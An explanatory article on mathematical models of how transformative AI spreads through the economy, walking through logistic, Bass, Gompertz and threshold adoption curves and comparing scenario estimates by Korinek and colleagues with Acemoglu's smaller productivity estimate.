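# Models of the gradual spread of transformative AI, and how to test them

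## What does a model of AI's gradual spread describe?

Models of the gradual spread of AI are sets of equations that track how AI systems improve, how people and organisations adopt them, and how much the economy changes as a result. Researchers build them to estimate how long it takes for most work to change once AI can do most kinds of work, a question on which well-informed people differ by decades. Economists and sociologists developed much of the mathematics to describe how farmers adopted new seed and factories adopted electric motors, and few researchers have so far adapted it to AI. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found many conceptual frameworks for the spread of AI but only a few formal models.

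Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters have since tended to define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the think tank RAND. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, a highly capable system that nobody used would not qualify. Any forecast of when transformative AI will arrive therefore includes a guess about how fast people will put it to use, even if the forecaster never states it.

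### Capability, access, use and effect

Suppose an AI system learns to review a commercial lease as well as a junior lawyer does. The capability exists from that day, perhaps only inside the company that trained the system. Lawyers gain access when the company adds the feature to a product they can buy. Use begins when they send their leases through it. The system affects output only if their firm then handles more leases with the same staff, or the same leases at lower cost. If every lease still waits six weeks for a bank's approval, the firm may use the system daily and still complete no more deals.

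People often take a figure for one of these as evidence about another. Access and use, for example, can differ widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Forecasters make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

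### A cup of tea as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with rules for how fast each one changes, given their present values. A cup of tea at 80 degrees in a room at 20 degrees is a small example. The tea's temperature, T, is the state of the system. Its rate equation is

dT/dt = (20 − T) / τ

The left side of the equation is the speed at which the temperature changes, in degrees per minute. The right side is the gap between the room and the tea, divided by τ (the Greek letter tau). τ is a parameter, a number that stays fixed while the state changes. Here it depends on the cup, and is larger for a thermos flask than for a saucer. If τ is 20 minutes, the tea loses 3 degrees a minute at first, but only 1.5 by the time it has cooled to 50 degrees. At 20 degrees the rate is zero and the tea has reached equilibrium, a state that the system stays in unless something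 disturbs it. τ is also the time constant, the time the tea takes to close about 63 percent of its initial gap, so after 20 minutes the tea is at about 42 degrees.

The tea also shows feedback, which means that a quantity affects its own later rate of change. The cooler the tea, the more slowly it cools, so the feedback slows the process. A rumour's feedback, by contrast, speeds up its spread at first, because everyone who hears it can pass it on. Models of adoption usually contain both kinds of feedback, which together produce an S-shaped curve.

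### Three equations

A template with three equations covers most models of AI's spread:

Capability: dC/dt = f(C, D)

Adoption: dD/dt = g(D, C, A)

Output: Y = h(C, D)

C is capability, which determines the technical reach of AI, the share of work tasks that AI can do well enough to be used. D is the diffusion share, the fraction of work within that reach that people actually do with AI. A is absorption capacity, the most change that institutions can make in a given time as they retrain staff, revise procedures and amend laws. Y is output relative to what the economy would have produced without AI. The letters f, g and h stand for rules that each modeller has to supply, and most of the disagreement is about them. Some modellers leave D out of the capability equation because they expect the pace of laboratories' progress not to depend on what customers do.

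The template has no separate equation for access, because a developer can add a new capability to a chatbot almost immediately. A modeller who thought that price, licensing or export rules prevented many people from getting access would need to add one.

A rough version of the output equation multiplies three numbers. If AI can do 40 percent of work tasks, people use it for a tenth of that work, and each use saves a quarter of the cost, the saving across the economy is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI developer Anthropic, uses much the same inputs: the tasks that AI affects, its diffusion across them and the gain per task. The future path of each is an assumption in the paper's scenarios, which run to 2030. The model therefore calculates growth, wages and unemployment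 from a given speed of adoption, but does not explain that speed.

Some models give capability and adoption separate equations because the two may have different causes. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models, while advances in capability follow a different logic. Roman and Bertolotti don't separate the two. In their rate equations, each technology grows towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. The variable that grows can represent performance, production or demand, so the model can't show performance rising quickly while demand lags.

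*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) has a similar problem, though it otherwise comes close to the template, with one curve for technology and another for the coverage of institutions. The paper first treats the technology variable as a level of diffusion, and later as raw growth in capability, such as computing power. It then sets the coefficient for friction between capability and its effect on society to about 1, which amounts to no friction, on the grounds that the growth of infrastructure directly drives market expectations in the current boom. That may be true of share prices, but it's a weak reason to assume that hospitals and courts respond as quickly.

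### What "gradual" can mean

In the template, "gradual" can mean a slow rate, a long delay or the absence of jumps. To see the difference, suppose that a capability appears in year zero and doesn't change afterwards. Also suppose that the diffusion share starts at zero and closes its gap to 100 percent the way the tea closes its gap to room temperature. The figures below are calculated from invented parameters and are not forecasts.

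| Hypothetical path of adoption | Diffusion share after 5 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rate: time constant of 20 years, no delay | 22% | 53% | 63% |
| Long delay: nothing for 15 years, then a time constant of 2 years | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Fast, without jumps: time constant of 2 years, no delay | 92% | 99.9% | about 100% |

When AI spreads at a slow rate, institutions have steady work and a steady supply of evidence. Under a long delay, little changes for fifteen years and sceptics seem to be right, but then half of the entire change happens in under a year and a half. Someone who had planned for the slow rate would not be prepared for such a rapid change.

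None of these paths contains a jump, not even the fast one, so the claim that there will be no jumps is much weaker than it sounds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used "slow takeoff" in 2018 for a world in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Sarma and colleagues describe that as continuous, and as extremely rapid by historical standards. The AI Futures Project, among those best known for expecting explosive change, states in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its own model has no discontinuities, and compares its growth curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. A history that is slow on average can also contain a jump. For example, a diffusion share could stay at 10 percent for twenty years and then rise to 70 percent within months of a change in the law.

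### Decades of adjustment, or AI that clears its own path

Sarma and colleagues use the term "diffusion crux" for the dispute over how quickly AI would transform the economy and society if it reached human-level capability. They separate this from the question of takeoff, which concerns how fast capability itself improves. Fast takeoff could occur with slow diffusion, in which case there would be rapid progress inside laboratories and little sign of it outside. A person can therefore expect human-level AI within a few years and economic transformation in the 2040s or later without contradiction.

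Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread slowly and that the transformation will take decades. In a later guide, they argue that impacts will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Their reason is that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm in failing to modernise it. They add that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most workflows. The parts that remain slow are often held back by regulation or some other external constraint, which a better model does little to ease.

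Narayanan, in a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that each stage of the process has its own limits on speed. Researchers herd around the same popular ideas. Products need reliability as well as capability. Users have to learn, and organisations, laws and norms have to change. The term "diffusion" can mislead here, because *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, uses it for the changes to organisations and norms, which the template places under absorption.

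The original essay's best evidence concerns tasks where errors have serious consequences. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through a loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

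The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes the opposite view. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital had to buy earlier predictive software, connect it to its records and train the staff, but a single doctor can open a general-purpose chatbot in a browser and consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Individuals can therefore adopt AI before their institution does, sometimes against its rules. AI laboratories face even fewer obstacles because they are lightly regulated and skilled with their own products, so the group expects AI to speed up AI research before the rest of the economy has adjusted. The resulting systems could help with the remaining obstacles, even by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Sarma and colleagues add that such systems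 might learn on the job and adapt to each organisation, and that anyone who waited might lose out to commercial or geopolitical rivals.

The two sides disagree about A, the template's term for absorption capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people and institutions set it and that it hardly responds to capability. On the rapid view, it is a function of capability, A(C), that rises steeply beyond some level of C. Neither version is convincing for all work. The most eager adopters set the pace where a single professional can decide to use AI, but one eager user changes little where a regulator or a court has to consent. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that industrial uses face more barriers. However, much of what slows institutions down is paperwork, training and planning, work that capable AI might do.

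Present data can't easily settle the matter, because the rapid view depends on systems more capable than those the data cover. The two camps also disagree about what to count. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes. In that survey, about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

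### Hybrid corn and the dynamo

The economist Zvi Griliches established much of the quantitative approach to studying diffusion in his 1957 paper *Hybrid Corn*. Hybrid seed yielded more than ordinary seed, but breeders had to develop suitable strains for each region. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each area, to summarise each area's history by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. In Iowa the share went from a tenth to nine-tenths in about four years. Alabama reached a tenth roughly a decade after Iowa. Griliches explained the differences largely by profit. Much of the delay in some areas arose because seed companies went first to where they expected the best market. The speed of adoption depended on farmers, who switched faster where they gained more from the new seed.

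An earlier study showed why counting adopters is not enough. In 1943, the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross reported that most Iowa farmers planted only part of their fields with hybrid seed in the first years after adopting it.

When economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison had opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners who did electrify put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to suit the flow of work in lighter, single-storey buildings. That often required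 a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that was still in good condition. Sarma and colleagues, drawing on David and later work, put the lag between first adoption and productivity gains across manufacturing at two to four decades.

A farmer could switch a field to hybrid seed in spring and harvest the gain that autumn, but a factory owner had to rebuild the factory before gaining much from the dynamo. This probably explains more of the gap between four years and forty than any difference in how good the two inventions were. AI has uses of both kinds. Sarma and colleagues also warn against applying the dynamo's timetable to AI, since software can reach users almost instantly through the cloud and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself.

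## Why does adoption follow an S-shaped curve, and what can change its shape?

Griliches described each area's switch to hybrid corn by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. The simplest equation with those three parameters is the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced to describe population growth. Economists can derive it by assuming either that people copy one another or that nobody does, so a good fit to adoption data doesn't show why people are adopting.

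### Copying and the logistic curve

Let F be the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. It starts near 0 and approaches 1 as adoption nears its ceiling. Suppose that firms take up AI only after they see another firm use it. A firm without AI then adopts at a rate proportional to F, say qF per year. The firms still without AI make up a fraction 1 − F of the total, and multiplying the two gives the speed of adoption:

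dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

If q is 0.4 per year, adoption at 1 percent grows by only 0.4 percentage points a year, because there is hardly anyone to copy. At 50 percent it grows by 10 points a year. At 99 percent it is back to 0.4 points, because hardly anyone remains to do the copying. The solution of the equation is

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the date by which half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The curve is symmetric around that date. It takes about 4.4/q years to climb from a tenth to nine-tenths, so Iowa's four years correspond to a q of about 1.1. While F is small the curve is almost exponential, and with a q of 0.4 the number of adopters doubles about every 21 months.

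### The Bass model

The logistic equation can't explain how adoption begins. If nobody has adopted, F is zero, the rate is zero, and nothing ever happens. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model with an extra term, p, for people who adopt without copying anyone:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Bass called p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. *Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion* (2012) links p to outside influences such as mass media coverage, and q to word of mouth. The curve is S-shaped only when q is larger than p. If q is zero, adoption slows from the first day. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic.

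Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are close to the averages that marketing researchers have found for past products. About 3.6 percent of eventual adopters adopt in the first year, most of them without copying. Just under two years after launch, copying overtakes p as the larger source of new adopters. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of models of this type, give the date of the fastest growth:

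t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.7) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

Adoption grows fastest after about 6.2 years, when 46 percent have adopted and the share is rising by 11 percentage points a year. The share reaches 81 percent after ten years and 97 percent after fifteen. A publicity campaign that doubled p to 0.06 would bring the peak in growth forward by two years, to 4.2 years.

Data that start late may show little effect of p. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to household solar installations from June 2016 onward. The estimate of p was consistent with zero, so the two curves fitted equally well. This is only weak evidence that publicity never mattered, because p mainly affects adoption before there are many adopters to copy.

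A modeller multiplies F by the ceiling to get a number of firms or people. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) treats the ceiling as a key unknown, and early data give only a poor estimate of it.

### The Gompertz curve

The Gompertz curve, named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, is an S-curve that isn't symmetric. Its equations are

dF/dt = cF ln(1/F) and F(t) = e^(−b e^(−ct))

where c sets the speed and b shifts the curve in time. In the logistic equation the factor that slows adoption is 1 − F, which barely changes until a good part of the market has adopted. In the Gompertz equation it is ln(1/F), which drops steeply from the start, from 4.6 when F is 1 percent to 2.3 when F is 10 percent. Growth therefore peaks earlier, when 37 percent have adopted, and a long tail follows.

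If a logistic and a Gompertz curve both take ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the logistic grows fastest after five of those years and the Gompertz after 2.7. Going from 90 to 99 percent then takes another 5.5 years on the logistic and 7.6 on the Gompertz. When yearly gains begin to shrink, a forecaster using the logistic curve should expect adoption to eventually double, while one using the Gompertz should expect it to reach 2.7 times its present level.

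### An S-curve in which nobody copies anyone

Now suppose that firms decide independently. Each firm knows how much AI would save it in a year, and adopts once the yearly cost falls below that saving. An insurer that processes thousands of claims would save more than a bricklaying firm, so it adopts while AI is still expensive. The share of firms that have adopted by any date is the share whose saving exceeds the cost on that date. If most firms have middling savings, few adopt at first, many adopt as the cost falls through the middle of the range, and few are left to adopt after that.

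For example, suppose the median firm would save $10,000 a year by using AI, one firm in ten would save more than $30,000, and one in ten would save less than about $3,300. If the annual cost of AI falls by 18 percent a year, it takes about eleven years to drop from $30,000 to $3,300, so adoption takes about eleven years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

The likeness to the logistic curve can be exact. Suppose that the logarithm of firms' benefits follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and looks much like the normal distribution. Let m be the logarithm of the median benefit and s the spread. The share of firms whose log benefit exceeds some value x is then 1 / (1 + e^((x − m)/s)). If the cost falls at a constant rate δ and equals the median benefit at time t₀, its logarithm at time t is m − δ(t − t₀). Putting that in place of x gives

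F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(δ/s)(t − t₀)))

This is the same logistic curve, with δ/s in place of q. In the example, δ is 0.2 per year and s is 0.5, so δ/s is 0.4. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to these firms would find a steepness of 0.4 and might well attribute it to imitation, even though no firm copied another.

In the threshold model, better AI affects adoption in the same way as cheaper AI. Raising every firm's benefit by a quarter has the same effect as cutting the cost by a fifth. The model therefore explains why adoption in the template's equation should depend on capability, an explanation the basic Bass equation does not provide. The threshold model can also produce curves that are not S-shaped. If half the firms gain a great deal from AI and half gain very little, adoption rises, pauses, and rises again once the cost is low enough for the second group.

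*Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) models individuals in a similar way. Each user chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine based on which is more useful to her, which may vary with characteristics such as education. Users are unsure at first how useful ChatGPT will be, and revise their estimates as they learn. Adoption can therefore rise in such a model even if the price stays fixed and users don't imitate each other.

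### Opposite advice from the same curve

A government that wants to speed up the use of AI needs to know which mechanism drives adoption. The table compares three policies in two imaginary economies, with figures calculated from the equations above. In both economies, adoption follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.4, and 1 percent of firms have adopted AI so far.

| Policy | If firms copy each other | If each firm weighs its own benefit against the cost |
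|---|---|---|
| Give AI to another 4 percent of firms, chosen at random | The rest of the curve moves forward by about 4 years | Those firms have AI early, and all others adopt when they would have anyway |
| Publicise the results of early users | More firms adopt without waiting for a neighbour, and others copy them | No effect, if firms already know what they would gain |
| Halve the price for good | No effect, because price isn't in the equation | The curve moves forward by about 3.5 years |

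When a government can end a subsidy also depends on which of the two models is right. If firms copy each other, it can withdraw the subsidy once enough firms have adopted AI for the rest to follow. If firms weigh benefits against costs, some of the money goes to firms that would have paid the full price. Firms that adopted only because of the subsidy may give up AI when it ends, unless most of their cost was a one-off expense such as retraining staff.

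Real firms probably do some of both. Sellers' costs may also fall as they sell more, in which case a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect without any copying. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1994 extension in which Bass and others combined the mechanisms by multiplying p + qF by a factor that depends on the percentage change in price. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, that factor is constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with a larger p and q. So even where imitation is real, a fitted q may include the effect of falling prices.

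Reorganising work around AI usually costs a firm more than the software does, and cheaper software does little to reduce that cost. A chatbot subscription is cheap compared with a lawyer's salary, for example, so a law firm that hasn't adopted AI is unlikely to be waiting for the price to fall.

### Ceilings that move

Every curve so far has had a fixed ceiling. This is a reasonable assumption for hybrid corn, since the number of cornfields hardly changes, but each new generation of AI can do tasks that the last one could not. To see the effect, let U be the share of all work that people do with AI and K the share that AI could do, which is its technical reach. Adoption by copying then follows

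dU/dt = qU(1 − U/K)

Suppose that K is 40 percent, U has reached 36 percent and q is 0.4. Adoption is close to its ceiling and grows by only 1.4 percentage points a year. A new generation of AI then raises K to 60 percent. Adoption now grows by 5.8 points a year, even though the users haven't changed. The diffusion share, U divided by K, immediately drops from 90 to 60 percent, though nobody has stopped using AI. A fall in the diffusion share can therefore be a sign that AI has improved.

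Marketing researchers faced this problem with successive generations of electronic products. In a model that John Norton and Frank Bass published in 1987, which Langrené and colleagues reproduce, each generation has its own S-curve, brings new customers into the market and draws others away from the generation before. A worker who switches from a chatbot to an AI agent, which carries out several steps of a task by itself, would count as a customer the newer generation took from the older one. The linked ceilings in Roman and Bertolotti's model can also lead to booms and busts.

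For AI, the most explicit version is in Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a framework meant for investors and managers. Barr scores a company from 0 to 10 on how far it has put AI to use, and argues that a single logistic suffers from "low ceiling bias" because it can't take account of new capabilities. He therefore adds three logistic curves together:

| Wave | Ceiling (points) | Steepness (per month) | Midpoint (months) |
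|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation AI, such as statistical prediction and simple automation | 4.0 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Generative AI and agents | 3.5 | 0.42 | 36 |
| Autonomous AI | 2.5 | 0.32 | 60 |

The sum looks like a staircase with rounded steps. A company that follows it has 2 points at month 18 and just under 4 at month 27, when its progress has slowed to about a fifth of the peak pace. An analyst who fitted a single logistic then would estimate a ceiling of about 4. But the second wave lifts the company to 5.75 points by month 36, and the third lifts it to 8.75 by month 60.

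Barr set all nine numbers in the table rather than estimating them statistically. He fixed the ceilings so that they add up to 10, and calibrated the steepness and the midpoints to the pace at which companies have adopted technology. He then tested how the results changed when he varied the steepness by 20 percent and the midpoints by six months. The model calculates only a company's position on the curve, which is the month when the curve equals the company's score. With the base values, the bank JPMorgan Chase, which scores 8.22, would be at month 57, and the smaller Zions Bancorporation, which scores 3.80, would be at month 25.

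Another parameter sets how much each ceiling rises as AI improves. It is 0.31 for healthcare and 0.09 for construction, so an increase of 0.5 in Barr's index of AI capability would raise the ceiling by about 16 percent in healthcare and 4.5 percent in construction. Barr derived the parameter values from experts' judgements of how many more tasks AI could address in 2024 than in 2020, and capped the total rise at 35 percent.

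Barr also compared companies' scores for 2021 with the change in their profit margins over the next two years. Across ten companies the rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. He notes that the sample is too small to establish a cause and that the scoring was retrospective. The result also doesn't test the three waves, because the scores come from a checklist and don't depend on the curve's shape. The timing of the waves is the weakest part of the model. The model measures time from the start of each company's own programme, but a ceiling that rises with the technology has to depend on the calendar date. On the base values, a company that began in 2015 would have been halfway through the generative wave in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

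### Curves for AI adoption

Researchers have published several other S-curves for AI, but estimated only some of them from data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses logistic curves to project how fast employers in five American metropolitan areas will deploy AI agents. Gupta and Kumar assume a steepness of 0.85 per year for the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.48 for New York, with ceilings of 92 and 78 percent. At those rates, deployment takes about five years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling in San Francisco, and about nine in New York.

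They chose these values from a wide range. The lower bound, 0.25, comes from a logistic curve fitted to nine yearly surveys of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, from 2017 to 2025. The upper bound, about 2.1, comes from a projection by the research firm Gartner. The same climb takes almost 18 years at the lower bound and two years at the upper, so the bounds rule out very little. The McKinsey curve also accounts for only 70 percent of the variation in the surveys, which is low for a smooth curve through nine points. The surveys began with older kinds of machine learning and ended with generative AI, so one reason for the poor fit may be that the ceiling moved partway through.

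The midpoints are harder to defend. Gupta and Kumar date San Francisco's to early 2024, which would mean that half of all the deployment that will ever happen there had happened by then. They cite as support McKinsey's finding that 62 percent of enterprises were experimenting with agents by mid-2025, but a company that is experimenting has usually not yet handed over much of its work.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) tracks weekly users of an AI document-analysis tool among 1,200 staff at a single large company over 18 months. The tool began as a separate chat window, became part of the staff's normal software after six months, and could carry out tasks by itself after twelve. Use dipped during this period, and neither a logistic nor a Bass curve can fall. Their typical errors were 1.76 and 1.84, compared with 0.41 for the paper's own two-component model and 0.73 for a logistic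 with a temporary bump added. The comparison is evidence against simple S-curves for a product that changes twice in 18 months, but it rests on 40 observations and can't show how AI spreads between companies.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with earlier technologies in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They fitted Gompertz curves to the adoption of language models and of technologies such as mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles. For language models from 2020 to 2024, they found b = 0.927 and c = 1.31, and the curve accounted for 87 percent of the variation. Language models had the highest speed and the lowest displacement of any technology in the comparison. The researchers conclude that language models skipped the usual slow start, and they call this pattern "hyper-growth".

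However, the speeds aren't directly comparable, because Occhini and colleagues rescaled time before fitting each curve so that the dates in every technology's record had the same spread. A c of 1.31 is therefore a speed relative to the length of the record. Over five yearly observations it would mean about 0.9 per year, but over forty it would mean only 0.11. The rescaling also places time zero in the middle of each record, so b measures how far a technology had come by then, which for language models was 40 percent of the ceiling. A technology whose record began decades before it took off would score worse on b however fast it later spread. The data for language models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and start in 2020 because its collection opened that year. They therefore miss any slow start before then.

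A larger problem is that the curves count different things. For phones and computers, researchers usually count sales or owners. For language models, Occhini and colleagues added up the speakers of every language for which at least one conversational model was openly available. All Hindi speakers therefore enter the total on the day a developer releases the first such model for Hindi, whether or not they use it, and people who speak two covered languages count twice. In the template's terms, this total measures access, which can jump overnight, while the curves for phones and computers measure adoption by people who had to buy a device.

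## How do models combine what AI can do with how much it is used?

An S-curve follows one quantity, so it can track what AI can do or how much people use it, but not both. Economists need both to estimate AI's effect on output, and they usually multiply them. Korinek and colleagues do this in three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030.

### Reach, use and gain

Korinek and colleagues divide work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as one review of one contract. A law firm can use AI for some contracts while its lawyers read the rest unaided. Three quantities describe how far AI has spread:

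- m, the affected mass, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Each task counts in proportion to what employers paid for it before AI.
- d, the diffusion share, is the fraction of the instances of those tasks that people or firms perform with AI.
- a, the gain, is the fall in the cost of an instance when AI is involved, measured as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 percent, or equivalently that productivity on that instance rises by 57 percent.

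Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work that people do with AI. Including the gain gives an estimate of how much AI raises productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula includes 0.6, labour's share of income, because m is a fraction of labour costs, and labour accounts for only 60 percent of all costs.

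The formula applies Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 2 percent of all spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, then according to the theorem, productivity across the whole economy rises by 0.2 percent. Economists estimate the effect of AI by adding up these gains over every task. The total is the same whether AI helps a worker do a task or replaces her, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

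In the middle scenario, which the paper calls "substantial change", AI affects 30 percent of tasks in 2030. People use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and the gain is 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

AI is then involved in 12 percent of all work and raises productivity by about 3 percent. This approximation is slightly above the exact solution of 2.9 percent because tasks that become cheaper take up a smaller share of total spending, so further savings on them raise productivity less.

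### How the scenarios reach 2030

In all three scenarios, m and d follow logistic curves and a follows a straight line. Korinek and colleagues fix each logistic curve with a ceiling and two points, an estimate for mid-2026 and a value they assume for the start of 2030. The ceiling is 100 percent for d and 62.4 percent for m, which is the share of American employees in what they call cognitive occupations (management, the professions, sales and office work).

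Those choices determine how steep each curve is, so the speed of adoption follows from the assumed end point. In the modest scenario, d takes about 19 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 8.6 years in the substantial scenario and 5.9 years in the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, AI spreads more slowly than hybrid corn did in Iowa.

For mid-2026, the researchers put m at 0.14 and d at 0.10, which means that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work. For d, they started from a US Census Bureau survey which found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. They lowered this to 10 percent because firms that have adopted AI use it on few of their tasks, and only some of the time. The correction is sensible, but its size is a judgement. They based the starting gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on field trials and the experience of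 leading firms. It is about a quarter of the gain that other researchers estimated from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude.

The table gives the main assumptions for 2030 and the results.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, m | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
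| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
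| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The formula gives an overall productivity gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although none of the three inputs differs by more than a factor of three. Among the inputs, the affected mass is 2.5 times as large, the diffusion share 3 times and the gain 2.7 times. Because the formula multiplies them, moderate disagreements about each input can produce a very large disagreement about the economy.

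GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also install more capital. When AI takes over an instance completely, computers and data centres do work that employees used to do, so firms need more computers and data centres. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital earns about 40 percent of income, this adds roughly 5 percentage points to GDP, on top of the 3 points from productivity.

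How easily the economy can build that capital largely determines who benefits. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent it earns. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. With the same amount of AI in use, the average wage would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI if the stock grew by only 1 percent, and 30.1 percent higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at an unchanged return.

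### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of the same formula to argue that AI's effects would be modest. He showed that if AI works by cutting the cost of individual tasks, we can estimate its effect on productivity from just the fraction of tasks affected and the average saving on each. Korinek and colleagues split that fraction into m and d.

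*What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an MIT article on Acemoglu's work, reports his estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, with productivity growing by roughly an extra 0.05 percent a year. One of his inputs was a finding that AI might be able to affect about 20 percent of US job tasks. In the three-part formula, his estimate corresponds to an m of 0.20 and a total productivity gain of 0.005, so the product of d and a has to be about 0.04. With a gain of 0.30 per use, people would be using AI for only 14 percent of the work within its reach after a decade.

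In the substantial scenario, d × a is 0.18, more than four times Acemoglu's value, while m is only one and a half times his. Most of the gap between the two therefore comes from how much people use AI and how much they gain from it. Even the modest scenario is faster than his estimate, with a GDP gain of 1.6 percent by 2030.

Researchers who use the formula can also disagree about what counts as an affected task. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applies Acemoglu's method with its own inputs in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could do 45 percent of the work therefore doesn't count, although the savings might be almost as large as in a job that does.

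### What happens to displaced workers

The productivity formula doesn't include unemployment, so Korinek and colleagues add a labour market with two groups of occupations. AI affects tasks only in the cognitive group. As firms automate those tasks, they need fewer cognitive workers, while demand for electricians, nurses' aides and builders grows as the economy gets richer. Some workers therefore have to move from the cognitive group to the other.

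Two obstacles slow workers' moves into growing occupations. The first is that people struggle to find work outside their own field. From past data on job changes, the researchers estimate that searching in the other group is about 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own. They keep that value in the modest scenario and lower it to 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one, partly because managers and professionals, who make up much of the cognitive group, have rarely left it. Only 10 percent of those who found new jobs after unemployment left cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. The second obstacle is that employers in the growing occupations take time to advertise new posts.

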